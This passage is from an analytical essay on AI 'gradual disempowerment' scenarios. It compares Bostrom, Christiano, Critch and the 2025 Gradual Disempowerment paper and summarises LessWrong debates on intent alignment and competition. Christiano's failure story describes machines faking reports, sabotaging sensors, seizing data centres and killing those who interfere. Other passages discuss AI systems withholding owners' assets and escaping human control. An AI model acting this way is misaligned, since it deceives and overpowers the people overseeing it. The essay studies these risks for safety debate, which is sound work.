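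| Time scale | Relatively long, with no figure | Possibly a few years | From little more than a year to decades | No forecast |
| Remedy | A singleton that redirects evolution | Intent alignment | Less competition, and AI systems and companies that strongly prefer not to harm people | Limits on AI, stronger human institutions and international coordination, but no full plan |

Selection is a major cause of the failure in all four accounts, but they differ in what is selected. Bostrom had in mind agents that copy and modify themselves. In Christiano's story, developers and institutions keep whichever methods score well. In Critch's, the market favors the faster company. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds competition between states and between cultural patterns, and gives a small real example of the latter. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat met a volatile and sometimes manipulative character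 that called itself Sydney. They posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce Sydney-like behavior even in another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats Sydney as an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily, though it acknowledges that Sydney did little harm. But people did much of the spreading, so the example falls short of a culture that no longer needs people to carry it on.

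In all four accounts, people can get richer even as they lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first but collapse before machines can do every task. If that is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that people are keeping their influence.

All four accounts also warn that early choices may become irreversible, but for different reasons. In Bostrom's account, no single agent can restrain all the competitors. In Part I, the AI systems work against reform. In Critch's, companies end up running facilities that people depend on and cannot capture. In the 2025 thesis, people lose the bargaining power they need to demand change. In each case, the best time to act is early, when there is little visible harm.

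*Gradual Disempowerment* keeps Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted" as relative and absolute disempowerment. It calls even the relative kind an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen. Its example from culture is the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many of their artists now produce remarkable work with modern tools and reach wider audiences, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

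### From lost value to lost influence

The biggest change is in what people stand to lose. Bostrom feared losing the things we value, whoever ends up enjoying them, while the later stories are mainly about losing human influence. If AI systems ran everything and ignored human wishes, but led rich and happy lives of their own, this would be a catastrophe by the standard of the 2025 thesis, though it might be only a partial loss for Bostrom. People can also lose what they value without losing control to an outside power, as Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers do when they lose consciousness.

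*Gradual Disempowerment* judges a society by how well it satisfies human preferences and sets aside whether the result is ethical or just. This avoids an argument about what is truly valuable, but culture shapes what people want, a difficulty the paper partly acknowledges. After enough cultural drift, people might be content with an arrangement their grandparents would have hated, and by their own preferences little would have gone wrong. The paper argues that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare, but this partly replaces preferences with welfare as the standard. Bostrom's definition counts the erosion of core values as a loss in itself, which requires saying whose values those are.

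The later stories also start from today's police forces, software firms and tax offices rather than from a posthuman civilization. The meaning of "gradual" changes as well. Bostrom expected a whimper to take a relatively long time, but Christiano's and Critch's stories could unfold within a few years. In these stories, a gradual failure is one that happens in many small steps, even if the steps come quickly.

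### Fitting the AI stories into the 2002 categories

Taken literally, none of Bostrom's four definitions covers the Production Web. Humans die out, so it cannot be a crunch, which requires human life to continue. A bang requires Earth-originating intelligent life to go extinct, but automated companies that can negotiate, design and build are arguably a form of intelligent life. Shrieks and whimpers both require posthumanity, a term Bostrom reserved for beings that "we might one day be able to become", and nobody in Critch's story becomes an automated company.

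But Bostrom's examples are looser than his definitions. His bangs include a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device, so he evidently did not think that a surviving machine ruled out a bang. The remaining obstacle is that a bang has to be relatively sudden, but he wasn't strict about that either. He lists runaway global warming as a bang. He left out air pollution and a gradual loss of human fertility because he thought they were too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster, and did not mention that they would be slow.

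By those standards, the Production Web could pass as an unusually slow bang. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch described "gray goo", an imagined swarm of self-copying nanorobots, as essentially a faster variant of the self-multiplying factories in his flash economy. Bostrom had listed gray goo as a bang.

Critch also sketched a slow war in which both sides reluctantly build more and more autonomous weapons, and casualties mount until nobody is left. The scenario has no human survivors and no posthuman stage, so the only one of Bostrom's categories it could fit is the bang, and it fits only if a long war counts as "relatively sudden".

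If people survive but never regain control, which of Bostrom's categories the outcome belongs to depends partly on what the machines are. The same was true in his footnote about a superintelligence that holds humanity back.

If the machines do not count as posthuman and people go on living much as they do now, the result is a crunch, because humanity never develops any further. A crunch does not require a world government, since Bostrom thought other stable social arrangements might also stop progress for good. He also listed a crunch driven by evolution, in which genetic selection slowly lowers people's intellectual ability before they can become posthuman, though he expected other developments, such as genetic engineering, to make this irrelevant. Classing this as a crunch suggests that gradual change under selection is not enough to make a whimper if it happens before humanity becomes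 posthuman.

AI might instead give people much longer lives and far greater abilities, but no say in how the world is run. In Bostrom's terms, this would be a shriek, because some form of posthumanity would have arrived, but only a very narrow version of it.

The outcome is a whimper only if the machine civilization counts as posthuman and then drifts away from what we value. Bostrom's definition of posthumanity seems to exclude machines that were never human, but his appendix includes machine intelligences in the posthuman world, so he did not keep to the narrow meaning. The closest match is the ending of Part I of Christiano's story, in which present-day values have little influence in a civilization spreading through the stars. But people in that story lose control while the civilization is being built, whereas Bostrom's whimper is the decline of one that already exists.

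Under Bostrom's 2013 classification, a technologically mature world in which people are permanently powerless would probably be a flawed realization.

### Is a slow loss an existential catastrophe?

In February 2024, a critic on LessWrong estimated a less than 0.1 percent chance that either part of Christiano's story would lead to an existential catastrophe. The critic used a definition associated with the philosopher Toby Ord, which covers extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. The critic counted a collapse or dystopia only if it would be stable over billions of years.

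Few disasters meet that standard. Isolated tribes in the Amazon would survive the breakdown of technology they do not use. The world recovered from the fall of the Roman Empire in roughly a thousand years. A permanent dystopia would take a lot of coordination, which the critic did not expect from many AI systems failing in different directions. The critic also assumed that each system would run less than about 1 percent of the world and that companies and governments would introduce them years apart, leaving time to learn from mistakes. If an AI-run company used too much oxygen, for example, there would be protests and lawsuits, and then regulation. (The oxygen comes from Critch's story, not Christiano's.)

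Some readers replied that the critic was thinking of the wrong stage of the story. One accepted that the AI systems might be individually weak, have competing goals and coordinate badly, but thought this hardly affected the danger. This reader argued that protests and lawsuits work while people still control the media and the government. Later, AI systems would negotiate among themselves over how much oxygen to use, and human opinion would matter only if some of them cared about it. Another reader put the chance of human extinction in Christiano's scenario at about 90 percent, pointing out that humans have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without planning to.

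The critic then acknowledged that other readers were imagining much more capable systems, employed as chief executives or heads of state, and became less confident in the 0.1 percent figure. The critic still thought extinction was unlikely, because AI systems with different jobs would keep one another in check. For example, if an AI executive let a factory consume too much oxygen, an AI journalist would have reason to report it, and an AI policymaker could respond.

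Neither number came from a model, and much of the gap between them reflects different assumptions about how powerful the systems are. The comparison with Rome has a separate weakness, because nobody who came after the empire could prevent recovery forever. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that his "bang" differs from an ordinary accident or war mainly because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and people probably cannot get rid of them.

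One reader raised the case in which people survive but cannot change anything. AI systems might keep a minimum number of humans alive because that is easy to measure, while living conditions are bad and institutions are beyond repair. The critic objected that this stretched "existential" to cover everything wrong with the world. The reader then narrowed the claim to suffering on an astronomical scale, such as a dystopia that lasts for thousands of years. Bostrom's definition is broader, since a permanent and drastic loss of potential need not involve suffering. It could therefore include a comfortable but powerless humanity, which would not meet the reader's standard or the critic's.

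### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that an AI catastrophe can build up slowly. She calls the usual picture, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster on a huge scale, "decisive". Under her alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

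Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, and fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and people who no longer trust what they hear resist efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

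Kasirzadeh contrasts the two routes using systems analysis, which studies how disturbances spread between connected parts. On the decisive route, all the damage starts from one superintelligence that can reach every important system, and nothing checks its growth. On the accumulative route, many AI systems each damage a few areas, the effects combine, and society gradually loses its ability to correct them.

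Her account is gradual only up to the trigger. It is closer to Christiano's two parts combined, a slow loss of control followed by a breakdown, than to the 2025 thesis, in which the economy could keep growing and nothing needs to collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Her answer explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and the world economy recovered from the pandemic. She also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms produce a catastrophe that is not existential.

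She quotes Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", the point at which humanity failed, and takes him to endorse the decisive picture. But a slow process can also have a decisive moment, if it passes a point after which nobody can reverse it. People might not agree at the time that it had passed that point, as in Christiano's story.

### Would AI successors count?

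Someone could accept that humans will lose control, or even die out, and still deny that this would be an existential catastrophe. If AI systems were conscious and lived well, their civilization might carry on much of what matters. Bostrom's definition leaves room for this view because it refers to Earth-originating intelligent life rather than humans in particular. The Production Web would still kill everyone alive, but whether it was an existential catastrophe would depend on whether its machine economy included conscious AI systems that lived well. Critch's story gives little reason to hope for this, since its companies aim at something like maximum production.

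Kasirzadeh defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity instead. She calls this a pragmatic choice that follows most writing on AI risk and the stated missions of companies such as OpenAI, and says it doesn't diminish the moral importance of other sentient beings. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible economy devoted almost entirely to calculations that serve "human-irrelevant goals". Such goals could still be worth pursuing for the AI systems that have them, but the paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

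Bostrom also raised a consideration against accepting successors as a replacement. Most people alive today do not want to die, and many would like to see a posthuman world themselves. If a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition would be an existential disaster if it took eighty years, because almost all of them would be dead by then without some way to extend or preserve life. He called this a profound problem about value and did not try to solve it. But anyone who gives special weight to the people now alive has a reason to regard their deaths as a catastrophe, however well the machines live afterwards.

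## Would AI systems that serve their owners prevent the outcome?

Christiano, Carl Shulman and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy think that most stories of slow failure could not happen if every AI system really tried to do what its owner wanted. Critch and Kulveit's group think that people could have such systems and still lose control. The argument began in 2021 in the comments under Critch's post about processes that no single agent drives. It resumed in 2025, when a reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* linked to Kosoy's and Christiano's comments on that post.

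Kosoy objected that Critch's stories are about misalignment in the ordinary sense, because the automated managers and organizations in them do not serve their users' goals. She granted that systems serving different people might interact in a way that leaves everyone worse off, and Critch replied that this was what he had in mind. But she thought aligned systems could largely solve that problem. People could ask the first aligned systems to design AI that cooperates better, and the systems would have a reason to become more cooperative if there was even a small chance that others were doing the same.

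### The automated chief executive

In Critch's Production Web story, automated companies come to trade with one another, and each roughly maximizes production. Christiano asked what happens to the shareholders. He could not see why a company would maximize production if its AI systems served its owners. He argued that a company that served its owners would also automate fully, trade quickly and invest efficiently, so competition alone does not explain why the owners stop benefiting. He also wondered why machines that can build factories and supply electricity would let the oxygen run out if they cared about people.

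Another commenter doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. Companies aim to raise the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting the people who hold them. For instance, a decision that raises the share price but pollutes the local water can harm a shareholder who drinks it.

Critch answered with the case of an automated chief executive. At first the system meets the board regularly, and the directors correct decisions that stray from what they want. Then they find that these meetings make the company slow and uncompetitive, so they increasingly tell the system to act without consulting them. The system may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Other boards do the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but neither the boards nor their systems manage to negotiate a halt. Critch cited antitrust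 law as one obstacle to such a deal.

He considered this a bargaining failure among boards. The system is following its instructions, and the directors are content with its decisions given the competition they face. But they have no agreement that would let them all slow down.

Christiano thought the system was plainly misaligned. If nobody made any progress on alignment, he would expect existing machine learning to produce systems that keep him happy from day to day while drifting further from what he really wants. He argued that a system is misaligned if it takes someone's property and will not give it back on request, even if only daily check-ins could have prevented this. He also considered a system misaligned if it behaves well only when its owner can check and understands that its actions will lead to the owner's death.

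Critch has a good case about the early drift. The directors chose to give up the check-ins, and an employee who warns the boss, is overruled and gets on with the job is not disloyal. The ending is harder to explain this way, because no director told the system to withhold the company's wealth from its owners or use up their air. Critch said that by this point the machines' alignment with human values had gradually declined. Companies had agreed on simple objectives such as production, but not on complicated ones such as protecting what people value. He and Christiano therefore agree that the machines end up misaligned, but disagree about whether better alignment methods would have prevented this.

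### Alignment as a matter of degree

Part of the dispute came from two uses of the word "aligned". Critch thought Christiano treated alignment as a yes-or-no property, while Critch meant it as a matter of degree. He expected researchers to find ways to increase alignment, not to guarantee it, and he thought it unsafe to treat nearly complete alignment as complete. He illustrated this with the fact that multiplying 1 by itself a million times gives 1, while doing the same with 0.9999 gives almost 0.

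Suppose each decision an automated company makes preserves 99.99 percent of what its owners care about, and the losses multiply. After 10,000 decisions, about 37 percent is left. After a million, almost nothing is left (a fraction of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). On these assumptions, a system that looks almost perfect in any single decision could still ruin its owners because it makes so many decisions.

The calculation assumes that errors are never corrected. A system that wanted to serve its owners might notice that it had drifted and ask for correction, and small errors would then shrink over time. Critch called this possibility a basin of convergence around perfect alignment, but he doubted that the basin was wide or that anyone could define it without considering how the other parties bargain. Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he did not think the automated chief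 executive was anywhere near the borderline.

One participant suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different check-ins. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and Critch's explanation is natural. If each correction takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The participant guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as systems became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

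Christiano also thought the story conflicted with Critch's earlier view that companies would solve alignment for commercial reasons, since nobody wants to use an unreliable system. In the story, people adopt less reliable systems to gain speed and end up unable to collect any profits. Critch replied that he expected companies to release a system once it was reliable enough to give its owner a competitive advantage, which is a lower standard than being safe for a world full of such systems.

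Rohin Shah, who summarized Critch's post for his newsletter, thought the story would no longer be very plausible if people either solved intent alignment or became much better at coordinating. Critch agreed. Shah still thought one more technical researcher would probably do more good working on alignment, though he put more weight on which topic the person found interesting.

Christiano thought intent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web, but he did not think alignment would be enough to make the future go well. He said in the 2021 discussion that AI could bring many existential risks besides misalignment. Later that year, in his interview for AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that people succeed, and he expected a loss close to 100 percent if they failed completely.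 He added that misalignment accounts for a minority of the ways humanity may fall short of its potential.

### Honest advisers and powerful governments

Shulman argued that governments would find out in time and act. If their AI systems were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, superintelligent advisers would tell leaders that they were going to die along with everyone else. He put the combined economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

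At home, the advisers would help a government detect and suppress an AI company whose products threatened to overthrow it. Internationally, only a handful of powers would have to agree, and they could make large sacrifices and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman expected them to act as they have on nuclear war, where leaders' own lives are at stake, rather than as they have on climate change.

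The argument depends on power staying concentrated. Shulman said the situation could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers, or gave them weapons of mass destruction before anyone could stop them. He also thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks despite good advice. He agreed with Critch that competition matters, because it is the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems so much freedom. But he thought reasonably effective alignment would remove "a supermajority of the risk".

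One commenter answered with a new version of Critch's flash war, in which automated weapons systems start a conflict too fast for people to stop. Here, the military AI systems try to serve their governments but are bad at bargaining. They recommend automatic threats of retaliation and persuade the leaders, in good faith, that these will prevent a catastrophe. Something triggers the threats and war begins. The leaders either have no time to intervene or decide that the AI systems are still their best hope of winning.

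Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over irreversible control to such incompetent systems. He expected any AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons by itself to be at least decent at forecasting the danger. The commenter thought leaders who had seen the systems do well in many other areas might wrongly assume they were good at forecasting too, and pointed out that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. This is a gap in Shulman's argument, since honesty does not guarantee good judgment. But the scenario only works if AI that is powerful enough to fight the war can't foresee it.

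### When the wrong people gain power

Critch himself replied to Shulman that the danger might grow too slowly to alarm anyone. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. A group emerges within A that cares more about efficiency. The change is subtle enough that the leaders of A and B never meet to regulate it. The group's fully automated companies make A more productive, until A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power over the group, and to keep up, B lets a similar group develop. Eventually these groups also lose control of their companies, through carelessness or by choice.

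For most of this story, the AI systems do what their users want, but the users who gain power do not much care whether humanity survives. Better alignment would not remove that danger and might make those users more effective.

Christiano asked why people who care only about power would win against people who care about human flourishing but also invest to gain influence. Critch thought culture B would often find it easiest to copy or invest in culture A's automated businesses, which would spread those businesses further. He also expected the production-minded parts of both cultures to work together well because they share a simple aim, while the cultures themselves kept competing.

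Christiano tested this with an example about widgets. Suppose the American and Chinese widget industries could make more widgets by sharing what they know. An American company that gave its knowledge away would do worse than one that sold it, so competition would favor selling. The United States would also want the company to sell. Christiano saw no reason for the two industries to cooperate better than the two countries. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. This explains how they could cooperate but not why the deal would hurt their owners, and the discussion ended without settling that question.

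### Christiano's own gradual failure

Critch's post reminded Christiano of a story he had written a few months earlier, which he published in April 2021 as *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. The failure is "outer" because the problem lies in what developers train the systems to achieve. Christiano assumed that the systems pursue what their training rewards, though he considered this somewhat unlikely.

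The story begins with an economic boom, as machine learning takes over factories, construction, investment and weapons design. Soon nobody can evaluate a factory design by looking at it, so people judge by results. This causes some embarrassing failures. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that do not exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from the city still look good.

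People fix these problems sensibly. They audit the auditors, add more cameras and penalize a system if anyone later discovers a fraud. When drones can steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to their owners, new regulations and surveillance make the attacks traceable. Each repair works, but other machines design and run it, and people understand less and less about how it keeps them safe. For a while AI watchdogs explain real dangers, but eventually people can't tell true warnings from false ones and stop listening.

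By this time, the whole economy is geared towards keeping problems from being reported. The easiest way to do that permanently is to take over the reporting, so machines sabotage sensors, seize data centres and replace the training data with an endless supply of good reports. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere, leaving humans dead or powerless while the records show no problems.

Christiano wrote that, compared with what he expects, alignment in this story is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He thought the story might lie between the 10th and 20th percentile on each count. In the story, the world goes from somewhat strange to unrecognizable in roughly three years. He thought the real transition could take anywhere from 3 to 30 years, and that a slower one would be much less dangerous because people would have more time to solve the problem.

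In the story, Christiano concedes much to Critch. People could still shut the machines down quite late, but no country can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and the US defence establishment's priority is to keep up with China. Society fails despite doing many sensible things. Christiano also agreed that people might have escaped by foreseeing the danger and making deals, or through a strong and competent world government, all remedies that Critch would recognize.

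But Christiano did not concede the central point. When Critch asked which machines were misaligned, Christiano replied that all of them were. Each looks for actions that people will approve of in hindsight, regardless of whether people get what they want, and their combined result is what each was trying to produce. He contrasted this with a story in which machines try to help people but their interactions stop them from succeeding. He said aligned watchdogs would explain to people how the sensors were going to fail and advise them on how to prevent it.

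A reader asked why no inspector AI would earn an easy reward by exposing the plan. Christiano answered that the plan would have to look harmless even after someone had pointed out every problem with it, perhaps because it involved machines or computer systems too complicated for people to understand. This makes honest warnings harder to use than Shulman's argument suggests, because a leader may be unable to tell a truthful adviser from the other systems that offer reassurance or alarm.

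### The same objection in 2025

In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the failure could happen if people solved alignment at little extra cost, citing Kosoy and Christiano. He admitted he had not read the paper closely. One participant thought it a bit sad that readers rated such a brief opinion so highly. Another, writing on behalf of the paper, said Greenblatt's objection was an obvious one that the paper had not directly addressed.

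Greenblatt expected people to go on controlling organizations, and many of them to have AI representatives that look after their interests. Shareholders, directors and politicians would ask their AI systems whether a new way of running things would leave them powerless, and if the answer was yes, they would choose something else. This would work even if nobody cooperated or cared about humanity, as long as each person was selfish enough to hold on to power.

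Tom Davidson makes a similar argument about money in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People will no longer earn wages, but some will still own capital, and superhuman AI can invest it for them unless misaligned systems sabotage the work. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the human owners of capital.

Both arguments describe protection for people who already own or control something. Greenblatt said the typical person should not find his view reassuring. He expected that almost everyone might soon be out of work, and he worried that some people would use AI to seize far more power. He claimed that some humans would stay in control and could cheaply keep the rest alive. One reader summarized this as most people losing control while a few keep it, and feared that the few might be just one to three people.

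People who accept this forecast still disagree about how bad it is. In a LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's essay on the paper, one commenter imagined a billionaire who takes over the world and kills almost everyone except his ideological allies. The commenter reasoned that this would not be an existential catastrophe, because AI systems would still obey the billionaire and he would have a very rich life, so humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled. Another reader found the idea disgusting and thought such a future would terribly impoverish human diversity and values. By the standard of the 2025 thesis, nearly everyone in that world would have lost their influence, even though the AI systems obeyed their owner.

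### Whose wishes count?

Kulveit answered critics of this kind in a February 2025 LessWrong post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. Alignment researchers had often told him the problem could wait, because either aligned AI would solve it later or everyone was doomed anyway. He questioned how people would get an AI that serves them personally. The most capable systems are likely to come from powerful companies and governments, and weaker AI will already have changed those institutions by then. An AI that faithfully serves a company or a state may do little for its customers or citizens.

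In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Greenblatt argued that few leaders would be foolish enough to put an AI in charge of their organization and align it to a mission statement instead of to themselves. A defender of the paper replied that chief executives and prime ministers direct their institutions toward some personal aims, but also serve the institution's need to grow or keep its power, and receive status and money in return.

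Another participant gave an example in which an AI comes to serve an institution without anyone deciding that it should. A government starts using a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want it to care about world peace and others want it to put their own country first, so its instructions are muddled, and factions compete to rewrite them. The AI fails to arrange global cooperation and ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, while everyone else permanently loses influence. Greenblatt agreed that aligning AI to a target seriously at odds with humanity's interests could cause an existential problem. The remaining disagreement is about whom AI systems will serve. He expects people with power to insist on systems that serve them, while his opponents expect institutions to end up with systems that serve the institutions themselves.

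The same difference affects what an honest adviser could do. A critic of Greenblatt imagined someone asking their AI whether they were losing power. The AI says yes and adds that only a massive reform of government would help, but it cannot advise on anything that might destabilize the government because its overseers would object. It offers mental health advice instead. The example is a joke, but it describes a system that tells the truth and still cannot help its user, because someone else decides what it may do.

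Kulveit also accused critics of playing a "shell game", in which they rely on the state to repair the economy, on culture and democracy to restrain the state, and on economics or politics to repair culture. He finds each answer reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture would all depend less on people at the same time. This criticism applies less well to Greenblatt, who relies on the AI systems themselves.

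Some readers of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* thought Kulveit should spend less time on why people resist the argument. One had stopped after the paper's summary because the scenario seemed unlikely, and thought most people who ignored it had done the same. Another asked for detailed examples of how a state or democracy might change over the next five years. A third said the story would have to work even if people had solved the problem of aligning an AI with one person. This reader was told that such a person would need the wisdom to use the AI well, and that great power tends to distort what people want.

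### Advice people do not want

Another reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* was torn between the two sides. On the hopeful view, someone asks an AI what is going to happen, hears that it will be bad, and asks what to do about it. The gloomy view is a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies the preferences of people who lack wisdom will not create it out of nothing.

For example, suppose half of the US officials responsible for Covid tests early in the pandemic had asked their AI systems how to avoid banning the tests, and the other half had asked how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment. The tests might still have been illegal. Similarly, a race among AI developers would continue if half of the decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to stop it and the rest thought the idea was stupid.

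The reader thought Christiano was wrong to infer misalignment from people ending up unhappy or dead. People want things that conflict. Someone may want to live a long life and also want not to question a cherished belief, and an AI can't always give them both. If it respects the belief and the person dies as a result, it may have done what they wanted at the time. Developers could build an AI that gives more weight to the wishes people would endorse after reflection. But then it would be changing its users as well as serving them, and someone would have to decide which wishes count as wiser.

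A reply on the same page used one of Christiano's arguments, about people who care little for the long term. People who ignore good advice will lose influence, but those who listen can copy the strategies that bring power, so humans as a whole suffer only a one-time loss of influence. If 1 percent of people listened, human influence over the future might fall by a factor of 100 and then stop falling. The first reader answered that this does not work for problems that require nearly everyone to take part, as the treaty does.

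This is probably the best reason to doubt that intent alignment is enough, because it doesn't depend on a hidden flaw in the machines. It also fits Critch's board, which hears a warning and goes ahead anyway. It is less convincing when the danger is immediate and obvious, since people who ignore vague warnings about society may still listen to their AI's warning that they will be dead within a month.

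### Ownership without control

Mowshowitz, replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, said Cowen assumed that people would control AI systems because they would own them. Mowshowitz thought many owners would choose to give up control, because someone who wants a result can usually get it faster by giving an AI the goal, some resources and permission to act alone. Anyone who insists on approving each step loses to someone who does not. He stressed that this could happen without the systems disobeying, misunderstanding their instructions, rebelling or conspiring with one another.

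This argument extends the example of the automated chief executive from companies to everyone, but it doesn't answer Christiano's question. A system can make all its owner's decisions and still hand over the profits or stop when told. Greenblatt thought it perfectly fine to let AI systems make the decisions, as long as people choose how to spend the proceeds. Mowshowitz's argument also requires that owners will give up the power to take the resources back, or will no longer understand enough to use that power.

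Rulers have sometimes kept their titles while losing power to the people who governed for them. British monarchs, for example, kept their castles while Parliament took over the government. But a LessWrong commenter pointed out that kings who resisted, such as Louis XVI of France, had been executed, which encouraged later British kings to give way. The closest parallel would then be AI systems that seize some countries by force while others surrender peacefully, which looks more like an ordinary AI takeover than a gradual one.

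Mowshowitz allows that aligned AI could help. He calls it a bad idea to have AI solve alignment, because people would have to trust the system before they knew it was trustworthy. He thinks it makes more sense to ask an already aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment, though he would not want that to be the main plan. He worries that people may do something irreversible first, such as making very powerful systems available to everyone. Kosoy proposed much the same division of labour in 2021, without this warning about timing.

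### One payment or many

A defender of the 2025 thesis reduced the dispute to two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that the team's humans must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the defender expects Team A to survive, and its humans may no longer be in control.

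Greenblatt changed the example to two AI companies. He gave B a head start or a delay of up to three months, with every value in between equally likely. If alignment is already solved, B's AI can seek power just as effectively as A's while still obeying its owners, so B has almost a 50 percent chance of winning. If it isn't solved, B might spend an extra month on it. B then needs a lead of more than a month to finish first, which has a chance of 2 in 6. Greenblatt gave the alignment work a 1 in 2 chance of success, so B's overall chance is

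2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

B does three times worse than before, but the delay sets it back only once. Greenblatt thought his opponents were assuming that the loss would recur forever. Losing 10 percent of its relative power once would leave B with 90 percent, while losing 10 percent with each of twenty generations of AI would leave it with about 12 percent. The defender did expect some disadvantage to persist, because checking that the systems were aligned would remain expensive even if they were, and people willing to skip the checks would get ahead.

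### What would separate the two views

Both sides could start by agreeing on what an aligned system does when its owner is not watching. Christiano's remarks suggest a test in which an automated manager runs a business for months without check-ins, and the owners then ask it to explain what it did, return their assets and change course. He would call the system misaligned if it refused or had hidden something important, even if the owners had been pleased until then. If it complied but the owners found that competition had still left them with a company they no longer wanted, that would support Critch.

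Researchers would also need a model with many companies, because a single company can't show what happens to a whole economy. They could give every simulated owner an agent that serves them perfectly, let the agents compete and bargain, and see whether the owners still control the resources after many rounds. If owners lose control only when the researchers make the agents less faithful, then keeping control depends mostly on alignment, as Christiano and Kosoy believe. If owners lose control even with faithful agents, Critch is right that cooperation is a separate problem. The researchers would have to measure ordinary people's influence separately, because on Greenblatt's view most people could lose theirs even if owners keep control.

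Companies could already measure the burden of check-ins by recording how many hours people need to review a system's decisions properly and how much business is lost during the wait. If the hours rise steeply as systems improve, the obstacle is technical and better alignment methods should help. If the hours stay low but companies still drop the reviews to keep up with rivals, the obstacle is the one Critch described, and a more faithful chief executive would not remove it.

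## Would competition squeeze out human interests?

Bostrom's hobbyists lose ground to rivals who reinvest everything, and in Critch's Production Web a company that waits for a human decision loses business to one that doesn't. Both stories work only if serving human ends is a large competitive disadvantage. If looking after people slows a civilization's growth by a tenth, rivals may soon leave it far behind, but if it slows growth by one part in a trillion, they may never do so. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano think the effect is tiny. Critch agrees about the long run, but thinks small disadvantages could still decide the outcome while machines are first taking over the economy.

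### Happiness as cargo

Shulman made his case in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, in response to Hanson's picture of colonists burning the cosmic commons. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin colonizing empty space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. Shulman expected the two to do almost equally well, because the Eudaimonians can behave like Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then devote resources to happiness.

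In the meantime, they only have to carry an instruction to do so later. A self-copying probe already needs an AI, star maps and a vast technical library, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Shulman guessed that the instruction might add a billionth to this. Since engines, fuel and factories could weigh far more than the data, he thought the extra load might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days' travel near the speed of light. A supernova or an unlucky gap between stars would make more difference than this delay.

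Because the universe is expanding, galaxies more than a few billion light-years away recede too quickly for anyone to reach. The race therefore ends while the two sides are still nearly level. In an endless universe without this limit, even this handicap would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones and take almost everything beyond them. The limit also means the Eudaimonians have no reason to burn up the last stars they settle, since there is nowhere further to go.

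Hanson commented that the plan works if the colonists are patient enough to compete as hard as everyone else first, which takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". One reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. Another commenter worried that settlers might have to spend all their resources defending their stars against later arrivals. The answer was that interstellar distances are large, and that settlers who felt threatened could use their resources quickly instead of saving them for trillions of years.

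Shulman relied on error-correcting codes to keep the instruction intact over many generations of probes. Such codes would not prevent the changes that Bostrom warned could come from learning and growth. Shulman's argument holds best for simple probes that do not need to rethink their goals.

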